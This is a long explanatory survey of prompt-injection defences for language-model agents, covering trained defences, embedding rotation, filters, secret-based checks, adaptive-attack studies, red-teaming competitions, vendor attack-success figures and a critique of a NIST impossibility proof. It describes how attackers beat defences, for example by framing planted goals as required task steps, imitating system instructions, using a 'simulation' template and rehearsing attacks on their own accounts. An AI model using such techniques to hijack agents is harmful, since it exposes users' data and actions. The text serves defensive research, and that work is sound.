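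$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before the training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gain g(y) compares how likely the answer y is now with how likely it was before the training. The loss falls as the wanted answer's gain rises relative to the unwanted one's. Measuring both against the frozen copy discourages the model from changing so much that it loses its ability to write, and β controls how strongly.

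At the start both gains are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers set β to 0.1. Suppose the wanted answer stays as likely as before while the unwanted answer's log probability drops by 20. The gains then differ by 20, multiplying by β gives 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

SecAlign stopped all the handwritten attacks in the main tests. The strongest of three automated attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time against Llama 3 8B with no defence, 45 per cent with StruQ and 8 per cent with SecAlign. The researchers tried the attack on 208 short tasks and counted it as successful if the reply began with a particular word. Answer quality stayed about the same in their main test, but scores on a broad knowledge test dropped by two to three points on the two models they checked.

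Later tests on agents gave much worse results. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, and ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents that use tools. The share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction could be the user's own request, and the model then gave no response.

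Meta SecAlign changes the training examples in two ways. It puts about half the planted instructions at the start of the data, so that position is a poor clue to which instructions are planted. It takes both the wanted and unwanted answers from the undefended model, because training on another model's answers had also taught the new model an unfamiliar style.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
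|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Gradient-based attacks that succeeded, short tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's zero in the second row means little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. The jump to 84.5 per cent in the first row is probably not a general benefit of the defence. The undefended Llama model often failed to issue a usable tool call or got stuck in loops, and the training fixed this for reasons the researchers could not determine. On Qwen3.6-27B, another open-weight model, the defence lowered task completion slightly, from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent. The AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after outside text, so the main figures reflect both defences. Tests without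 the repetition showed effects in the same direction.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a further problem in the loss. The frozen copy keeps the new model close to the old one, but the old one obeys planted instructions. On an input that contains an attack, the loss therefore holds the model near the very behaviour that training should remove. An ideal model would respond to an attacked document exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one:

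$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has such a model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute in training because the researchers made each attacked document from a clean one. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean document and keeps the rest of the formula the same. This puts more weight on examples where the planted text strongly swayed the undefended model, and less on those that model already handled well.

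The researchers also replaced the simple planted instructions with stronger ones, chosen from up to 240 attempts by an automated attacker. They report that Qwen3.6-27B with both changes lost no noticeable ability on nine benchmarks. They also report that a strong adaptive attack with 800 tries per AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8 per cent of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8 per cent against Meta SecAlign. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to a five-level hierarchy and gives more weight to more serious violations.

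### Separating instructions and data inside the network

In all these methods, a word enters the network in the same form whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. A model converts each token to an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an ordinary model uses the same embedding for a token whoever wrote it. Whether "forward" is part of an instruction or an email therefore has to be inferred from the surrounding text.

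Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two embeddings. If E(t) is the usual embedding of token t, the model receives

$$\text{E}(t) \text{ for an instruction}, \qquad R\,\text{E}(t) \text{ for data}$$

where R is a fixed rotation. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This preserves the length of every embedding and the angles between them. The relationships among words that the model learned in pre-training therefore survive within the data, and the model needs only fine-tuning to get used to the rotated version. The change adds no parameters.

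The researchers used ASIDE to fine-tune six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, with no attacks in the training data. For comparison, they trained standard models with special separators and a prompt explaining which part was data. They then placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and scored each model on whether it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little change in usefulness for most models.

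Averaged over the models, ASIDE cut the success rate of attacks planted in text from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark, and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another that used the StruQ researchers' attacks. The benefit varied widely by model. On the second benchmark, Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 47 to 8 per cent, while Llama 2 7B's hardly changed. In another test, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text the embeddings of instructions and left everything else unchanged. Attacks then succeeded almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself provides protection.

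An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned list of numbers to each data token. In the ASIDE paper's comparison, it did little better on average than the standard models. A simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in ISE's first layer, but much of the distinction had faded in later layers, whereas ASIDE kept it clearer throughout.

These experiments covered single requests, where it is obvious which text is data. The distinction is less clear in an agent's context, which includes the model's own earlier outputs, some of which may repeat what a stranger wrote.

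### A learned preference is not a rule

Each of these defences combines a step that ordinary software carries out with a response that the model has to learn or follow.

| Defence | What the software can ensure | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Datamarking | The mark runs through the whole document | Heeding the warning about marked text |
| Instruction hierarchy | Each message has the right role label | Following the ranking |
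| StruQ and SecAlign | The data contains no reserved separator | Ignoring instructions after the data separator |
| ASIDE | Every data token gets the rotated embedding | Treating rotated tokens only as data |

Labelling input as data is enough to secure a parameterised query. In a language model, the labelled text still enters the calculation of every later token. Training makes the model less likely to obey that text when the input resembles the training examples. It sets no limit on that probability for inputs nobody has tried, and an attacker can search for one that works.

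SecAlign's failure in agents shows how a model can learn something other than what its trainers intended. They wanted it to ignore instructions in the data, but it learned to ignore the last instruction. In training, the loss was the same either way. Varying the position of the planted instruction removed that shortcut, but there may be others that no benchmark has exposed. Adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign have succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

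A model that followed the labels perfectly could still be misled by false context, such as the job applicant's claim that the company has already approved them. The model would treat the lie as data, as its developers intended, and might recommend the applicant because of it.

Trained defences are still useful because they require no extra computation when the model runs and stop most of the crude attacks that people copy from one another. A developer can also add a separate check around the model to catch some of the rest.

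### Filters and the rarity of attacks

A filter for injected text scores each document before the model reads it, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. Some filters look for handwritten patterns or for similarity to a stored collection of attacks. Others are small language models fine-tuned on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, small enough to run on every document.

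*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes new detection techniques and tests some of them in the author's own open-source detector. It cites a trained filter that was 98.49 per cent accurate, with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Those figures come from 465 examples drawn from the same collection as the filter's training data, and performance on unfamiliar text can be far worse. One component of Munirathinam's detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, got a perfect score on artificial attacks built for the study but missed all 30 attacks in a new set of 50 business documents. A pattern-matching version of the detector caught about 92 per cent of planted orders to override earlier instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler ones that lacked the usual keywords.

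False alarms are a bigger problem than their low rates suggest, because most documents are harmless. Imagine that ten documents in a million carry an attack, close to the eight per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. A filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks finds about ten. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents, it also produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

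$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

where b is the share of documents that carry an attack (the base rate), r is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless documents that it flags. When b is tiny, f matters much more than r. Improving r from 99 to 100 per cent would add a tenth of an attack per million documents, while halving f would remove 5,000 false alarms.

A developer can raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Or the developer can keep the sensitive filter and send whatever it flags to a second check, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. The second check can be slower than the first and still add little computation overall, because it handles only about 1 per cent of the documents. The table uses invented but plausible rates to compare the options for a million documents with ten attacks.

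| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 1 in 14 |
| Original filter, then a check that confirms 95% of real alarms and 2% of false ones | 9.4 | 200 | 1 in 22 |

The last row assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both classifiers react to the word "ignore", both would flag the same harmless newsletter about computer security, and the second would remove few false alarms. Munirathinam's tests included 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks. Adding a detector that could flag a prompt on its own raised the false alarm rate on these prompts from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent. Ordinary mail would set off fewer false alarms than these deliberately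 difficult prompts.

The base rate also depends on who receives the email. If one in a hundred emails sent to a heavily targeted company carries an attack, half of the original filter's alarms are correct. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the system does after each one. Deleting 10,000 harmless messages would be intolerable, but asking users to confirm the assistant's next action in those cases might be acceptable, at least until they begin approving everything without looking.

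### Checks that use a secret or a second run

DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, tests how a document affects a model, whereas filters check what the document looks like. The software gives a separate detection model a secret string and an instruction to repeat it, followed by the document. If the model repeats the string, the document has probably not overridden the instruction. Otherwise, the software flags the document. The attacker cannot simply include the string in the planted text because they don't know it.

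An attacker could still try to write text that lets the detection model repeat the secret but then misleads the main model. DataSentinel's designers therefore treated training as a game, as Munirathinam notes, in which one side searches for planted text that gets past the check and the other adjusts the detection model to catch it. Their aim was the opposite of SecAlign's, because this kind of detector works best when planted instructions distract it easily.

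MELON, which Zhu and colleagues published the same year, compares an agent's actions across two runs. The software runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request masked, giving it the same outside text both times. Tool calls that depend on the user's request should differ between the runs. If the agent tries to forward the same email to the same address in both, the call probably came from the planted text, and the software stops it. Munirathinam's one-line summary mistakenly describes MELON as raising an alarm when the two runs diverge, but masking the request makes sense only if agreement is the warning sign.

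Both methods take extra time, because a model has to process the outside text again. They also detect only attacks that affect the model in a particular way. A detection model might still repeat its secret after reading a false statement in a CV, in which case the statement would go undetected. MELON could miss an attack that works only in combination with the user's task, such as the fake licence key that Zscaler found, because an agent with no error to fix might not buy one. It could also raise a false alarm when a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a document, since the masked run might lead to the same actions.

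## What happens when attackers adapt

DataSentinel, MELON and most other defences against planted instructions did well in their designers' own tests. Those tests mainly used static attacks, which are fixed texts written without knowledge of the defence, or general-purpose automated attacks not tailored to it. A determined attacker would study the defence, try an attack and revise it based on the result. Defences have done far worse in tests that use adaptive attacks, which imitate this process.

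### Why the order of moves matters

In a static test, the attack exists first and the developer then builds a system that has to withstand it. In real use the developer goes first and the attacker responds. If Risk(a, f) is again the risk to system f from attack a, then

$$\max_a \min_f \text{Risk}(a, f) \;\le\; \min_f \max_a \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

The left side assumes the defender chooses the best defence against a known attack, and the right side assumes the attacker chooses the best attack against a known defence. The left side can be zero even when the right side is high, because a defender can block any text they already have, if necessary with a line of code that deletes it. A static test gives a number close to the left side, but the owner of an email assistant faces the risk on the right.

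Security experts have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows how a system works. Researchers who study altered images came to assume the same after variants of simple attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers working on language models have forgotten this, and that their tests of defences are worse than those of a decade ago.

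A static test can also make a defence look effective when the model would have resisted the attack anyway. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new planted instructions, the standard static attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to stop nearly every attack. The generated attacks succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that did suppress the static attack.

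### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

| Family | Defences | What the defence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Marks or wording in the prompt |
| Training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning on examples of attacks |
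| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel, MELON | A check hidden from the attacker |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO uses gradients to find protective wording. The researchers tested RPO and circuit breakers against jailbreaks, and they tested the other ten defences against planted instructions.

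The study considers white-box attackers and two kinds of black-box attacker: those who see the model's output and the probabilities behind it, and those who see only the output. The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing power it took to break. They contrast these defences with good ciphers, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of chips can break in a day offers no such security.

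All the attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored them and used the best to propose better ones. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacking model had 32 sessions of five tries for each target, and training adjusted its parameters between them. The model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising texts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system per scenario. If the system had a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score.

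The search ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The first number in each table cell is the success rate of a fixed attack text from the benchmark. The second is the percentage of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
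| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

In the paper's most striking comparisons, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against Spotlighting from about 1 per cent to over 95 per cent, and against Meta SecAlign from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The 1 per cent figure comes from using Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which already has its own defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting had barely lowered the success rate even of static attacks.

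The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how little a static test can reveal. The fixed text never worked on it, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut that to about half. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' remark that prompt-based defences add no robustness, though they also say that results varied a lot between runs of the search. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

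The comparison is between one fixed text and the best of up to 800, so part of the rise may come from repetition rather than adaptation. This caveat helps defenders little, because the successful searches were usually short, with a median of 14 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting.

The four defences missing from the table were tested differently. Reinforcement learning produced jailbreaks that succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against circuit breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case tried. Against DataSentinel, the attacker tried to switch the model from one task to another, such as from judging the mood of a text to deciding whether it was spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the planted text passed the hidden check every time.

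Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's goal as a required step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not stop this. Attacks on StruQ imitated system-level instructions, and those on DataSentinel redefined the terms of the task. MELON compares two runs, only one of which includes the user's real request, so the search found texts that took effect only in that run. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a success rate of 76 per cent when it used no information about the defence and 95 per cent when it did.

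The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told the participants which defences they might face, but they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69 per cent. The comparison was uneven, because the search had one run at each scenario, while hundreds of people might have tried it. Three people attempted the full set. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent of the scenarios, and the search did better than the other two. Submissions often had a very low success rate. Against MELON, between 0.0 and 2.4 per cent succeeded, depending on the model, but the participants still produced 69 working attacks.

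Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, models and goals differ. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out a protocol for testing such designs with an attacker who knows the policy they enforce. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether they would resist such an attacker better than the other defences.

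### A defence built for adaptive attackers

Later work found a similar but smaller gap between static and adaptive results. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences from the same four families on two small open-weight models. For each defence, they recorded the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these strongest attacks was 21.7 per cent for static attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. But the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable, so this selection could explain some of the increase.

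He et al. attribute the gap to the way filters, hidden checks and trained models all react to whether outside text resembles an attack. The attacker controls that text and can reword it. Rewording it doesn't change the user's request, so the researchers' own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from that request.

They also found that an automated attacker tends to keep repeating one successful trick, so the training data it produces is narrow. RETA's attacker earns extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks did not use. In tests, none of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA more than 10 per cent of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92 and 3.75 per cent. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages equal 7 and 9 successes out of 240. The result is promising, but all six attacks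 were automated, and in Nasr and colleagues' study people found attacks that the automated search had missed.

*RAISED*, a defence paper published in October 2026, reports testing its model against an automated attacker called PISmith. None of PISmith's attempts came close enough to success to give it anything to improve on, so it learned nothing. The paper does not present this as proof of robustness. It limits its claims to static attacks and calls resistance to adaptive ones an open question.

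### Hijacking tests and public competitions

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Government red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

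CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a hostile program, which can enable almost any other attack, but they seldom succeeded with a multi-step extortion scheme.

Public competitions let many more people attack the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, success rates ranged from 1.5 to 6.7 per cent across the models, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant.

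Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent. The paper calculates these rates per user session, which may include several attempts. Of the 1.8 million individual attempts, 60,000 succeeded, or little more than 3 per cent. Gray Swan later replayed a selection of the successful attacks. A single query broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models.

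A later competition also required, in most scenarios, that the agent's final answer to the user show no sign of the harmful action it had carried out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, again including at least one against every model.

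| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The participants had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters. But each attack had only one turn to work. The rates also don't measure skill, because beginners' failures count as much as experts'. The results for Opus 4.5 are more sobering by scenario, because participants broke 13 of the 37 that counted.

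More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on hard science questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost twice as often under attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that people choosing a model for an agent could use comparisons like this one.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, often worked on the others too. The 44 sampled succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who breaks a strong model may therefore need little extra effort to break weaker ones.

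### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes success rates by kind of use and number of attempts. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and from a VentureBeat report on the Opus 4.6 system card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
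| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

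Opus 4.6 resisted attacks well in coding, but when it worked in a graphical interface it failed more often than not under persistent attack, even with its safeguards on. A buyer who saw only the coding result would wrongly think the problem was solved. Opus 5, from July 2026, closed much of that gap. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic describes the model as nearly immune to planted instructions in its own software.

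OpenAI has been more pessimistic, acknowledging in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Its models have had mixed results in outside tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the more resistant models in the concealed-injection competition, but on the benchmark of strong attacks used to test Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time.

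Google has the best recent scores, with attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition now succeeding less than 1 per cent of the time on its latest models. But replayed attacks are static, however inventive the people who first wrote them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) therefore built a stronger adaptive attacker, and concluded in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, that "prompt injection is not solved".

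The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 texts per scenario, for 320 queries in all, and the agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the agents, running on Gemini 4 Argon, got the target model to make a tool call of their choice.

| Target model | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
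| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacking model's strength made a large difference. Three weaker Gemini models ran the same swarm against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded in any scenario within 150 queries. Argon's agents were better at making the attacker's action look like something the user's task needed, and they converged on promising ideas faster. If this pattern holds, each new model will be better at attacking as well as harder to attack, and last year's test results will be less useful for judging this year's risk.

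These rates probably overstate how often an attacker could do serious harm to a Google product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences and aimed for tool calls that were unrelated to the user's task but mostly harmless, such as logging a health reading. They chose such goals because a model might follow planted instructions in general and refuse only when the action looks dangerous. A version of the attacker running on GLM-5.3, using AgentDojo's hostile goals, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences on, though it had only 25 queries for each. The report recommends adding layers of defence rather than relying on hardening the model alone.

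### A hundred tries at one per cent

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts.

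| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries to succeed. That helps if each try costs money or risks exposure, but it helps much less if a program can make a thousand tries overnight.

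Real tries are not independent, partly because some targets are much easier than others. At 4.7 per cent per try, Opus 4.5 should have failed 38 per cent of the time after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63. Suppose that one scenario in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. The average rate is 1 per cent, and it is still 1 per cent after a hundred tries at each. In general, if p varies between scenarios, then

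$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - (1 - p)^n\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n$$

so the simple formula applied to an average rate gives too high a figure. The concealed-injection competition fits this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or some 324 per scenario. Had they spread them evenly, with an independent 0.5 per cent chance each time, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios instead of 13.

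An adaptive attacker, however, uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so later attempts can be more dangerous than earlier ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes this pattern in the automated attackers used in Anthropic's tests. Google's swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, that figure would have risen to about 26 per cent by 320 queries, but it reached 34 per cent.

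Attempts against different people are also linked. If an attacker sends one text to a million users of the same assistant, an average success rate of 0.5 per cent across many texts does not mean that this text will affect 5,000 of them. A text that fails on one user's assistant will probably fail on most, while one that works may work on a great many.

### Whether lower rates deter attackers

Defenders can reply that few attackers resemble a swarm of agents or a crowd competing for prizes, and there is good evidence for this. Most of the planted prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed stock templates and seldom worked. Nasr and colleagues criticise filters but agree that they are useful in practice against unsophisticated attacks.

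The testers also had feedback that many real attackers lack. They saw the agent's tool calls and sometimes a score. A stranger who sends a hostile email usually learns nothing when it fails, and each new attempt gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

An attacker can get round this by rehearsing. Anyone can open an account with the same assistant, refine a text against their own mailbox, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's system then faces only one attempt, but that attempt is far more likely to succeed than an average one. CAISI's results suggest that rehearsal carries over well, since attacks its red-teamers developed on one set of tasks also worked on tasks they had not used. The developer can limit or ban the rehearsal account, but the attacker can open another.

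Whether an attack pays depends on more than its success rate. If a success is worth V to the attacker and each try costs c, the attack is worthwhile on average when

$$pV > c$$

Reducing p from 8.5 to 0.5 per cent, the difference between the weakest and strongest models in the 2026 competition, raises the average number of tries per success from about 12 to 200. That gives a criminal who wants any hundred mailboxes a good reason to go after users of a weaker model. Someone who wants the mail of one particular company can't switch targets, but 200 tries are still worth making if V is large enough.

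## What has been proved about complete protection

Unlike a test, a proof could cover every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. It could show either that a defence always works or that no defence of a certain kind can. For language models, researchers have mostly proved limits on what defences can do. The assumptions behind these results differ widely, and some of the results support weaker conclusions than their summaries suggest.

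### The proof NIST announced

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof that extends this reasoning to AI. NIST likens a system's guardrails to Gödel's rules and concludes that some prompt will always get past them. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

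In a preprint of the article, Vassilev (2025) starts from a policy Π, which sets out what the operator of an AI system will not allow. The set Γ_Π contains all the prompts that the policy blocks. Guardrails of every kind, from filters to safety training, count as a checker C. Given a statement T and a proposed proof p, C(T, p) equals 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker C_Π there exists a truth T_Π such that

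$$C_\Pi(T_\Pi, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for all } p$$

So at least one true statement has no proof that the checker can verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts x.
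3. Write a program that works through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program is short. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, or 30 bits if n is a billion, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, it would contradict the proof it had just found. It therefore never finds one, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

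Real systems limit the length of prompts, so Vassilev adds a second theorem for finite context windows. The theorem assumes that a system has far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. Nobody could test all the prompts one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens.

### A gap between the theorem and the announcement

The conclusion in the announcement does not follow from the theorem, though there seems to be no published critique of the proof. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails would stop it. Every prompt in the argument belongs to Γ_Π, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy blocks.

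The theorem cannot show that every system has a prompt that defeats it, because it also holds for systems that no prompt can defeat. A chatbot that blocks everything is useless, but no prompt gets past it. Its set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the theorem applies, and there are true statements about program length that its checker cannot verify. The same is true of a chatbot that accepts only ten approved questions.

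Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as an example of a statement T, but the proof uses the statement about program length. Proving that some statements of the first form are true but impossible to verify would come much closer to the announced conclusion.

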